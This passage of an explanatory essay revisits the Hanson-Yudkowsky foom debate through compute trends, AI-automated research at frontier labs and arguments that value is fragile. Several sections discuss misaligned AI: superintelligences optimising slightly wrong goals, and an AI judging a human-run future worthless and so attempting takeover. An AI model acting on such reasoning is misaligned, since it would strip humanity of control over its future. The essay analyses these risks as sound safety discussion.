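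Yudkowsky's forecast about computing power has done worse. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. The deep learning boom began in 2012, when researchers trained an image-recognition network called AlexNet on graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, or about 65,000-fold in total. Hanson's 2011 remark that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people push old methods harder fits this period well.

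Yudkowsky later attributed the reliance on computing power to the limits of the researchers, and did not think that intelligence inherently required it. One commenter on the LessWrong review similarly argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a few modern papers than from a shipment of modern chips. Nobody can test this, but even if the commenter is right, Yudkowsky was forecasting what would happen, and the hardware used for AI increased enormously.

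Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights separated the AI of 2008 from superhuman AI, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. One commenter countered that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took at most a couple of new ideas and much more computing power.

More recent evidence partly supports each man. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. If this method caused the change, one idea nearly doubled the speed of progress, which is a large effect by Hanson's standards.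 But several leading laboratories adopted the method, and none pulled far ahead of the others.

### The leaders and the pack

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff depended on AI designs staying incompatible. Hanson expected them to converge, as designs usually do once people start using a technology, and they did. An improvement to the transformer now helps almost everyone in the field.

A model's learned knowledge is harder to pass on. Commenters on the LessWrong review pointed out that engineers can merge two language models by averaging their weights only if both models had the same starting point, and that laboratories mostly retrain their models from scratch. But a rival can train its own model on answers from the leader's model, as hobbyists did with GPT-4.

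The leading laboratories are close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. The top score was 169 as of Epoch's 11 November newsletter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 in November 2025, so a three-point gap represents about three months of progress. The true gap may be smaller, because Epoch's range of uncertainty for Gemini 3 Pro alone was about seven points wide.

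Anthropic then raised the record to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. By 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside it at the top of the index. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best of them scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier, though this covers only one field.

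All of this favours Hanson, since a few months' lead over two or three rivals is far short of a lead over the rest of the world combined. Public rankings can understate the leader's advantage, however, because laboratories hold some models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The title of one analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, gives the size of the model's jump in capability. The analysis suggests that Anthropic may simply have trained a larger model, in which case the speed-up could be temporary. The jump may also be smaller than it looks, because the estimate relies on Anthropic's own test results.

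### Weeks or years

During the 2008 debate Yudkowsky at first defined a fast rise as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and later allowed two years. Language models have improved over several years without any such leap, which seems to favour Hanson, though Yudkowsky's prediction applies to the period after an AI can improve itself. In 2021 he conceded that ordinary scaling might take AI to human level or somewhat beyond without self-improvement, and that it might stay there for a while before a foom. This makes his view consistent with the gradual progress of recent years but harder to test, because gradual progress up to that point no longer counts against it.

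Hanson made a worse mistake about dates. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Seven years later, AI is doing a growing share of the research that produces new AI. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories publish how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. On the first measure, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's own figure of 26 percent for August, up from under 1 percent in February. The August figure rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work.

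METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI help, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. If the 80 percent share holds for both estimates, AI adds about four fifths to the old pace on the main estimate and about a third on the lower one.

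Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and investment. But in a November interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement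 a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though Kavukcuoglu seems to have used the term broadly, for AI that helps people to design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, added that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the process runs on its own.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took METR's report as a warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A single estimate whose lower end is close to no speed-up is weak evidence for that. But METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so this case does not yet support Hanson's expectation that bursts of self-improvement soon run out.

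Better measurements may not settle the matter soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. High scores also do not translate directly into finished work. When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work in November, none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees.

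Research automation could still produce the result Yudkowsky forecast, even though no laboratory is far ahead now. If the leader is moving twice as fast, a three-month lead contains twice as much progress, and an unreleased model that speeds up research could widen the lead before anyone outside noticed. Hanson would expect rivals to automate their own research at about the same time. Google's and Anthropic's reports suggest this is happening, but cannot show whether one company is gaining more than the other.

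The laboratories may also choose to delay the event that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discussed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each laboratory stop at common limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If every laboratory kept to such limits, a continued close race would be weaker evidence that Hanson was right, because the event would have been postponed.

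## What did the two men say about changing values during the debate itself?

Hanson and Yudkowsky said little about changing values in 2008, and much of it was in comments. Hanson expected the values of later minds to keep changing and did not seem troubled by this. Yudkowsky thought that a future in which almost nobody shares our values might contain nothing worth having, and he asked Hanson what good he expected from it. Hanson answered only part of the question. He also said that if Yudkowsky's forecast was right, he agreed with the plan to build a Friendly AI.

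### Values as something to forecast

Hanson mostly treated the values of future minds as something to predict. In "Evolved Desires", posted on 5 December, he assumed that the future would hold either a singleton or many competing powers. If there are many, he argued, those whose desires make them best at surviving and multiplying will come to dominate, so forecasters can roughly predict what they will want.

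One of his examples was patience. Children carry half of each parent's genes, so selection should lead parents to value a child's resources half as much as their own. Parents can reach later generations only through such relatives, so they should value the future half as much with each generation. If a generation lasts 28 years, that is a discount of about 2.5 percent a year. A creature that makes complete copies of itself, as an em could, has no such reason to discount the future. On this reasoning, our successors might care more about the distant future than we do, and many people would welcome this.

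Hanson also argued that selection favours caution about risks that threaten a whole lineage at once. Carl Shulman disagreed, because he thought competition would favour lineages that simply want as large a share of resources as possible. Such a lineage would be equally happy with a guaranteed 1 percent of the solar system or a 1 percent chance of all of it, so it would find war tempting. Hanson replied that when success depends on many gambles in a row, selection favours creatures that consider halving their numbers as bad as doubling them is good, and that such creatures would never risk extinction for a finite prize.

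Yudkowsky accepted much of the mathematics but not the conclusion about terminal values. He argued that a creature that wants as many descendants as possible will also be cautious when it expects many more gambles, because caution is the best way to get them. It would behave like a creature whose terminal values make it cautious, so selection could not favour one over the other.

Neither man asked in this exchange whether the winners' values would be good. But Hanson said the analysis could help people choose between a singleton and competition, so he saw a use for it beyond prediction.

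### How far would values move?

Hanson may have been calm about change partly because he expected it to be moderate. On 26 November he discussed psychological research that found people think more abstractly about distant things than near ones. He inferred that people tend to imagine the far future as a war against a united alien enemy. He wrote that they neglect both the likelihood and the value of a future with trillions of "quirky future creatures not fundamentally that different from us", who enjoy simple daily pleasures and mostly live in peace. He evidently thought such lives would be worth something.

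Yudkowsky objected that a bias towards one picture of the future is not evidence for its opposite. If people overrate a scenario with nine features, the real future may differ from it in only one. Hanson answered that people seem to keep adding matching features to a scenario no matter how many it already has.

Yudkowsky expected minds to vary much more. On 9 December he predicted that if we ever meet aliens, they will not have a sense of humour. He considered this the cautious guess, even though every person we know has one, because he thought only a small fraction of all possible minds would have anything like humour. The day before, he had described humanity as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, and said that his work was trying to imagine what lies outside that dot.

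The two men had partly different successors in mind. An em starts as a copy of a particular person, and Hanson expected people to make later AIs by moving the contents of human minds into new designs. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that drew little from any human brain. Hanson could reasonably expect the first ems to be like us, but ems that competed and altered themselves for long enough might end up very different.

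### The questions of 9 December

Hanson set out his view most fully in "Two Visions of Heritage". He described our inheritance as accumulated innovations, from the designs of bodies and minds to the habits of hunting, farming and industry. Competition produced most of them, and they contain beliefs and values as well as skills. Newer kinds of inheritance grow faster than older ones, so people switch to them when they can, as they once moved from hunting to farming. Ems would give up the biological body and keep the human mind. As this inheritance grew, Hanson wrote, "our beliefs and values should continue to change".

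Hanson almost certainly used "should" to mean that the change was likely, not that it would be right, because the surrounding sentences are predictions about ems and AIs. But he did not say that he regretted the change.

Hanson contrasted this with his version of Yudkowsky's view, in which a team of geniuses builds an AI that forever loves what the team wants it to love and is free to erase everything else we have inherited. Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly", and turned to Hanson's vision. He asked which changes in values Hanson would refuse to accept, and for an example of one that might happen. Yudkowsky thought that if very few minds in a universe want what you want, you should expect to find little of value there. So he asked which good things Hanson expected almost any future minds to bring about, even if hardly any of them valued those things for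 their own sake. If there were none, Yudkowsky argued, Hanson had described "a universe empty of value", and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

Yudkowsky was asking about goods that neither buyers nor sellers want. Friendship, for example, might survive among minds that did not value it if it helped them to compete, but it would disappear once something else worked better. An economist might answer that trade often produces good results that nobody intended, as when a baker who cares only about money feeds the town. But the baker's customers want bread, so that trade still serves somebody's values.

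Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a change in values, he suggested that ems might be only mildly upset about dying if many other recent copies of them were still alive. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him.

The example is mild, because an em that copied itself this morning and dies this evening loses only one day's memories. Someone who cares about their friends, projects and memories might feel much the same in that position without any change in their terminal values. Hanson did not name a change he would refuse to accept, or say which goods would survive if almost nobody valued them.

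A forecaster need not like the forecast, but Hanson was willing to evaluate changed values in at least one case. When Yudkowsky asked what he thought of this future, Hanson said that the ems' attitude to death did not seem terrible.

Three days later, Yudkowsky wrote about death very differently in a post urging readers to have their bodies frozen. He hoped that future people would stop thinking of anyone as disposable, and said he would try to change our course if he thought we were heading for a world where nobody cared about human life. Hanson praised the post. The two attitudes are compatible, because Yudkowsky was writing about people who have no copies. But Hanson was explaining why future minds might feel as they do, while Yudkowsky felt responsible for how they would feel.

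### What Yudkowsky wanted to keep

Yudkowsky wanted values to keep improving. He regarded the rejection of slavery as progress and hoped that human life would be valued more highly in the future than it was in 2008. He worried about changes that nobody had chosen or could reverse.

In a comment on 5 December, Yudkowsky said that an AI would need to change itself a billion times without altering its terminal values. He said it would also need to start with exactly the right values, because getting one of them wrong could turn a utopia into a dystopia. If each change independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of disturbing the AI's values, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent. Yudkowsky did not think testing would solve the problem, because an AI would face different conditions after the tests. Hanson asked why builders could not watch an AI's values as it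 approached human ability, and slow its development if necessary.

In a list of positions published on 11 December in reply to "Two Visions of Heritage", Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the value drift of a clumsy AI to end once the AI became clever enough to guarantee that further changes would leave its values alone. It would then keep for ever whatever values it happened to have. The changes that Hanson described have no such end point, since each generation can revise what it inherits.

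The list also explains why Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's picture of a team that tells an AI what to love. In 2004 he had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further, to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. Under this proposal, the builders must not write their own opinions into the AI. Yudkowsky himself imagined a superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and vanish once nobody needed it. He said he was not allowed to program even that preference into a Friendly AI.

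Hanson objected that someone who wants an AI to follow such a procedure still wants something, and that this is "still a love, your love". He allowed that it might be a superior one, but said many people would regard an AI taking over the world to carry it out as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to divide a pie into equal shares shows that they value fairness, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. He is right about the moral difference, but his example does not address Hanson's worry about people who never agreed to let anyone divide the pie.

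### Did they suspect a difference in values?

Yudkowsky changed his mind during the debate about how much his values differed from Hanson's. On 30 November, in *Singletons Rule OK*, he was puzzled that Hanson seemed as repelled by a single world power as he was by the lack of one, but he wrote that he did not think their real values were "that strongly opposed". He thought they might be describing their values in different words and focusing on different parts of them.

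Shulman was less sure. In the comments on that post, he listed three apparent differences. Hanson seemed to dislike the idea of minds happy to serve others, and to care more about the wishes of minds that want to multiply. Hanson also seemed to judge a population by its total welfare, so that more people could make up for worse lives, while Yudkowsky seemed to judge it by the average. And Hanson seemed more committed to his current ethical view, while Yudkowsky thought he was more likely to change his if he knew more. Hanson replied that he "really wasn't trying to lay out a moral position", and had only expressed mild horror at encouraging total war.

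Shulman was guessing from what the two had written, and Hanson neither confirmed nor denied the details. But Shulman's point about changing one's ethical views is useful, because the two men did not simply differ over whether to keep their own values unchanged. Yudkowsky expected to revise his moral opinions, and wanted to be sure that better knowledge and reflection were what changed them.

In a December comment under "Evolved Desires", Yudkowsky noted that Hanson seemed to regard an AI foom as "total war" and a finished Friendly AI as a "God" that would rule humanity. He concluded that they either pictured the process very differently or had very different moral reactions to it. He suspected that this difference accounted for "a large fraction of the real fuel in the argument".

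Yudkowsky's remark gave two possible explanations, only one of them moral, so he was not saying that their values drove the dispute. On 8 December he leaned towards the non-moral explanation, writing that Hanson must be picturing a very different outcome from his own. He admitted that Hanson could suspect him in turn of being emotionally unwilling to accept a future in which AIs with arbitrary motives do most of the work. The remark is also about how each man felt about a Friendly AI in charge of the world. The next day's questions, about values changing gradually under competition, raise a separate issue on which the two might also have differed.

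### Where Hanson agreed

Several of Hanson's statements suggest that he cared a good deal about what future minds value. In "Stuck In Throat", also posted on 30 November, he summarised Yudkowsky as concluding that if nobody could stop others from trying to build an AI that would foom, the only reasonable strategy would be to be the first to build one, with wants that its builders really knew and had carefully chosen. Hanson wrote that he did not disagree with this strategy, only with the forecast behind it.

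Yudkowsky asked Hanson to work out in advance what he would do if he turned out to be wrong about the forecast. Hanson first answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself to win or, failing that, for "those who most share my values". Yudkowsky thought this assumed the worst too quickly, and asked for a plan that might avoid a war. Hanson then said that he "might well join your coalition, given these assumptions". A week later, in "Wrapping Up", he wrote that declaring a plan to build an AI that would take over the world was a serious step, because others would see it as an act of war, but that Yudkowsky should go ahead if he were sure. He also said there that he was raising his children because they shared his values, and that AIs modelled on ems would match human values more reliably than other designs, which he gave as a reason for less concern.

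These remarks imply that Hanson cared what future minds value. But he was accepting a plan for a situation in which a single AI is about to decide everything. Yudkowsky's questions on 9 December were about a competitive world in which no single AI takes over and values change a little at a time. We can't infer from Hanson's willingness to join the coalition how much change he would have accepted in that world.

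### The closing remark of 2011

The Jane Street debate did not take the question further. In his closing statement, Yudkowsky said that one of the issues they "did not get into at all" was whether even a broad takeoff might look bad from a human point of view, because people with biological brains would be left behind.

This was true of that evening, but Yudkowsky had raised the same problem in December 2008. Hanson answered that AIs would need the institutions that kept peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating people. He was predicting how AIs would behave, and did not say what else would be worth having in a world they ran.

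## Why does Yudkowsky think a future with drifted values would be worth almost nothing?

Yudkowsky thinks that human values have many separate parts, that losing any one of several of these parts would ruin the rest, and that no mind would then work to restore the lost part. In December 2008 he asked what good Hanson expected from a universe in which hardly anyone wanted what we want. He published his own answer on 29 January 2009 in the essay *Value is Fragile*.

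Yudkowsky claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the minds that shape it inherit, reliably and in detail, human morals and "metamorals", the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. He admitted that his short essay mostly states a conclusion. He thought the full case drew on about 75 percent of what he had posted on Overcoming Bias and would take more than a day to summarise.

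### How the argument runs

People want pleasure, but they also want novelty, friendship, knowledge and freedom, and many would refuse a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky attributed this variety to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more offspring, and it gave our ancestors separate emotions that tended to have that effect rather than one overriding desire for offspring. People now follow those emotions for their own sake.

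Yudkowsky thought that a future without certain human values would be worthless, even if it lacked only one of them and kept all the others. He wrote that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all value, but that other blows would do less harm.

Yudkowsky also argued that good things exist because some mind wants them and works to create them, a principle he called "no free lunch". His standard counterexample to a mind that wants good things is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. It would not create music or friendship, even though it doesn't hate them, because they would use matter and energy that could go into paperclips.

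Yudkowsky argued that a goal can only be mistaken by some standard, and that a mind without that standard has no reason to apply it. He therefore rejected the common hope that a very intelligent mind would notice that its goals were mistaken and correct them. If someone offered a paperclip maximiser the ability to enjoy music, it would judge the offer by how many more paperclips this would produce. The loss would be permanent because nobody would be left who wanted to reverse it.

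### Three minds with one part missing

The essay's first test case is a mind with almost all human values except boredom. It works out the best possible experience and then repeats it until the end of time. Boredom seems useful to any mind because it prompts exploration, but a mind can stop exploring once it has found something good enough. Someone who has a thousand evenings to spend in restaurants and cares only about the food should try a few dozen, then eat at the best one every night. People want some novelty even after they have found the best restaurant, but Yudkowsky thought that most possible minds would not.

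This case matters for the competitive future that Hanson expected, because competition would probably preserve curiosity that increases output but need not preserve a wish for variety that only reduces it.

The second mind knows exactly which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it does none of these things. In effect it has become an "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that can give its user any experience. Yudkowsky did not object to the feelings themselves. He wrote that the future would be good if the mind pursued both the feelings and the real things.

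The third mind makes real discoveries but does not value experience, so it fills the universe with machinery that feels nothing. Yudkowsky was less sure of this example because he did not know whether such a mind was possible, and he said consciousness still confused him. But he thought a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be".

Most people would probably agree that a universe without any experience is worth little, whatever else happens in it. The other two cases depend on tastes that not everyone shares, and one reader commented under the essay that the repeated perfect experience did not seem bad to them. All three cases remove a large and familiar part of human values, so they do not show that a small change to every part would be just as destructive.

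### Strange descendants and broken inheritance

Yudkowsky did not object to descendants who are unlike us. He described a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like people, pursue pleasures he could not understand and trade goods he could not imagine, and said this is what the future looks like "if things go right". He had grown up on science fiction in which the villains enslave aliens and robots for being different, and he still sided with the heroes against them.

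Yudkowsky complained that the people he called cosmopolitan take some human values for granted without noticing. When they picture a strange civilisation that they would be happy to see, they picture beings who feel, learn, choose and do more than one thing, and these requirements are human values too. A civilisation that met none of them would seem dull rather than wonderfully strange.

Yudkowsky distinguished between changing values and losing them. People who reject a rule they grew up with normally do so because of another standard they already hold, such as fairness, as people did when they came to reject slavery. He argued that a change can only be an improvement by some standard, and that ours exists only in human brains. If future minds revise their values by standards that descend from ours, the results may surprise us and still be good. But if those standards disappear, later changes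 are as likely to go in one direction as another, and he expected almost all directions to lead to futures worth almost nothing.

Yudkowsky repeated this position in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that any artificial superintelligence built with something like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. In an online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, the two wrote that they care about minds in general, including minds with values nothing like their own, and called a civilisation locked for ever into the values of twenty-first-century humans "outright dystopian".

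They compared their position to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society may have to restrain people who would destroy tolerance. Most possible minds do not want a variety of civilisations, so someone who does should not give one of those minds absolute power. Soares illustrated this with a parable about an engineer who is relieved that an AI's values will at least be complex. The AI burns everyone for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that are as complex as the engineer hoped, with no two speeches alike, but that nobody watches.

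One reader objected to the essay by citing Yudkowsky's own story "Three Worlds Collide". In it, humans meet two alien species that inherited nothing from us, yet the humans care whether alien children suffer. This suggests that a universe without human values could contain beings whose lives matter. Another reader replied that the aliens stand for human differences of opinion. Even so, the objection shows that the essay's argument does not fully support its central claim. Yudkowsky argued that most possible goal systems lead to worthless futures, but some alien species might have evolved feelings and attachments without inheriting them from us.

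### Was the universe lucky?

Hanson wrote in the comments that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the "grand conclusion". He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or thought good values would become rare only at the stage after ours.

If good values are extremely rare, it seems a remarkable coincidence that the first civilisation we know of has them. If they are not so rare, whatever produced them here may also produce them among ems, AIs or aliens, and we have less reason to keep such tight control of the future.

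Yudkowsky replied that he had discussed this elsewhere as a "moral miracle" that is not really a miracle. The path evolution took to human values seems fortunate to us because we judge it by those same values. Another reader argued that a species may be very unlikely to evolve our particular values, but it is nearly certain to approve of whatever values it does evolve, so there is no coincidence to explain.

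This answers the charge of coincidence but leaves open how often evolution would produce something we would also approve of. A comment that appears to be Yudkowsky's gave rough estimates.

| Trait | Evolved aliens | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom that wants steady novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

The estimates for aliens are not especially bleak. If there is a medium chance that aliens want novelty, a galaxy of them might be worth a good deal even by Yudkowsky's standards. He seems to have thought natural selection was fairly likely to produce some of what we value. He was mainly pessimistic about minds that did not come from natural selection, while Hanson expected the first artificial minds to be copies of human ones. A reader complained, fairly, that the comment gave no arguments for its estimates.

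### Does fragility need extreme optimisation?

In the essay, a mind with slightly wrong values uses the whole reachable universe to pursue them. The argument that this would go badly is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, a school that chooses pupils by exam results may get good pupils until parents pay for coaching that teaches only the exam.

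*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, describes an extreme case in which a stand-in for what we want may match it well in ordinary situations but fail abruptly in unusual ones. A system that tries hard enough to maximise the stand-in will look for those situations. Even a perfect copy of human judgement would not solve this, because people are also unreliable judges of conditions so far from any they know.

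Several researchers have since tried to prove when this happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a model close to Yudkowsky's test cases, in which a person cares about many features of a world with limited resources and an AI's goal includes only some of them. They worked out the conditions under which endlessly optimising such an incomplete goal drives the person's total welfare arbitrarily low, mainly because resources that supported the missing features go to the ones in the AI's goal. They also showed that the person can do better by updating the goal over time, which is harder if the AI has already taken over.

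Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved that an AI whose goals are almost right can still cause a disaster. In one example, an AI controls a railway junction with four possible settings. People rate the best setting at 0.9, two slower ones at 0.7 and 0.4, and a crash at 0. An AI that agrees with them about the first three settings but rates the crash at 1 will cause the crash. In a second model, where the world varies continuously, some disastrous goal will pass any test of how closely it matches people's values, however strict, because it can differ from them only in a tiny region around the worst outcome.

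A third model bears most directly on Yudkowsky's essay, because its AI values everything that people value but weights those things differently. Suppose people value a world with amounts *a* and *b* of two goods at 2*a* + *b*, while the AI values it at *a* + 2*b*. The loss to people depends on which combinations of the goods are possible. If *a* + *b* = 1, the AI chooses only *b*, and people get half of the best value available to them. If *a*² + *b*² = 1, so that each further gain in one good requires giving up more of the other, the AI chooses some of each, and people get 80 percent of the best value.

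Cross and colleagues proved that pursuing a goal of this kind can be as bad for people as the worst outcome in which nobody could have more of one good without giving up some of another. A restaurant AI that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could therefore sacrifice satisfaction completely. They showed that such goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them, and they called the disastrous goal in their second model "not particularly natural".

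El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that how likely over-optimisation is to do harm depends on how often very large errors occur in the goal being optimised. If they are common enough, optimising it further can damage the true goal. Otherwise, the extra effort may merely be useless.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea of a mind that finds the best possible outcome. More computing power helps greatly with chess or theorem proving, but societies and ecosystems are unpredictable, so extra reasoning about them brings diminishing returns. This is a good reason to doubt that a mind could find the best possible outcome, but it is less reassuring about a mind that falls well short of that and still controls most of the world's resources.

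The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the idea in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) and did not consider the argument from Goodhart's law airtight. He has since pointed out that extreme optimisation matters most when two sets of values are similar. Even a half-hearted paperclip maximiser makes little that people want, but an AI with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness might behave much like a truly helpful one until it had the power to do something drastic.

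One of Yudkowsky's readers argued in 2009 that only a singleton could optimise one goal so relentlessly, and that competing minds would produce something more complicated. Carlsmith was not convinced that competition would be enough to make the future much more valuable. He wrote that a world of rival AIs pursuing paperclips, staples and thumb tacks might be better than one of paperclips alone, but he questioned how much better.

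### People against people

Carlsmith's main worry was that the argument would also apply to people, since nothing in it is specific to machines. If small differences in values are disastrous, they should be disastrous between people too. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standards their ideal futures would be nearly worthless.

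Even people who agree on a theory of value may want different things when they can have exactly what they want. Two people who both want as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which kind is best, and each would regard the other's universe as mostly wasted. Carlsmith extended this reasoning to the absurd conclusion that people can trust only their present selves, since reading a book might change their values. He did not believe this, and thought many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser.

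One way out is to suppose that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith called this a convenient hypothesis that nobody had defended. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, gives a reason for doubt by comparing reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres must be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart.

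Carlsmith concluded that the problem is partly about power, since people with different values live together because nobody gets to rearrange the galaxies alone. He added that a balance of power is not enough if everyone who holds power is indifferent to what is good. A reader of his essay argued that population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from ours, without obviously making it worse for us.

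He later noted that fragility also applies from the AI's side. An AI whose values differ slightly from ours may see a future run by people as nearly worthless, and so have more reason to risk a takeover. But an AI that could take over easily might do so even if it expected to get 99 percent of what it wanted under human control.

### Would a partial mix keep most of the worth?

How much is lost when values drift depends on how the parts of value combine. *On the fragility of values* describes a toy model in which the worth of the world equals the lowest score among a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. An AI whose goal omits autonomy has no reason to raise it above zero, so the world is worth zero. Adding an unwanted goal does little harm. If that goal can contribute at most one unit, an AI that maximises the total will never give up more than one unit of real worth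 to satisfy it.

The model assumes fragility, because it sets a future's worth equal to its lowest score. If worth were instead the sum of a hundred equal components, losing one would reduce it by 1 percent, unless the AI also took resources from the others. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers an intermediate case, in which worth is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. With five random factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.59, and one that scores zero on any of them is worth nothing.

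People with different values can sometimes share a future without losing much. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they could build a society with both. Forethought expected such bargains to work often, but not between groups that each want as much as possible of their own kind of good. It also thought that threats could destroy much of the gain. One of its writers, the philosopher William MacAskill, had once put the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at less than 1 percent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

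In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the example of a mind without a desire for novelty. They used it to show that an AI with many human-like desires might still produce a terrible future. They did not expect that exact outcome, because engineers who could get everything else right could probably also get novelty right.

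They distinguished an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of them. The first might devote a billionth of the universe to giving people a good life, while the second might devote nothing to it. An AI that "cared a little" could also grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or treat all animals as equal and build a paradise for nematodes. They conceded that nobody has to list every human desire, since an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, but they thought current methods were nowhere near good enough for this.

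### Knowing values and holding them

Language models provide some evidence on how hard it is to get human values into a machine. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. MIRI's researchers had often warned that people would struggle to specify what they want. Soares had compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett claimed only that GPT-4 had made good outcomes much easier to specify, not that it cared about them.

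Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that the difficulty lies in making it want those things. MIRI had made the same point in 2017 by noting that people understand that sex evolved for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. Yudkowsky said that the complexity of human values makes it harder to give an AI the right preferences, because more information has to get into those preferences, not just into its knowledge.

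Some commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human values and did not hold them. Others answered that the important question was whether a model would still behave well if it had much more power. One said there would be more reason for optimism if nobody could trick models into breaking their rules, even without extra filters. Yudkowsky thought language models were a small piece of good news because they might reason in readable sentences, but that the opacity of deep learning was much worse news.

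Models also learn unevenly from human writing. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* reports that a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received little training in how to behave, often changed the values in the texts it summarised. For example, it presented Australia's gun laws as a threat to liberty.

Barnett's evidence weakens the case that people could never describe their values well enough for a machine to use. It does not bear on the main claim of *Value is Fragile*, which is about what a future would be worth if the minds in charge lacked some of those values. It does affect how likely such a future is, but that question remains open because nobody has a reliable way to determine a model's values.

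## Why does Hanson regard alien descendants as normal, and what does Hanson fear instead?

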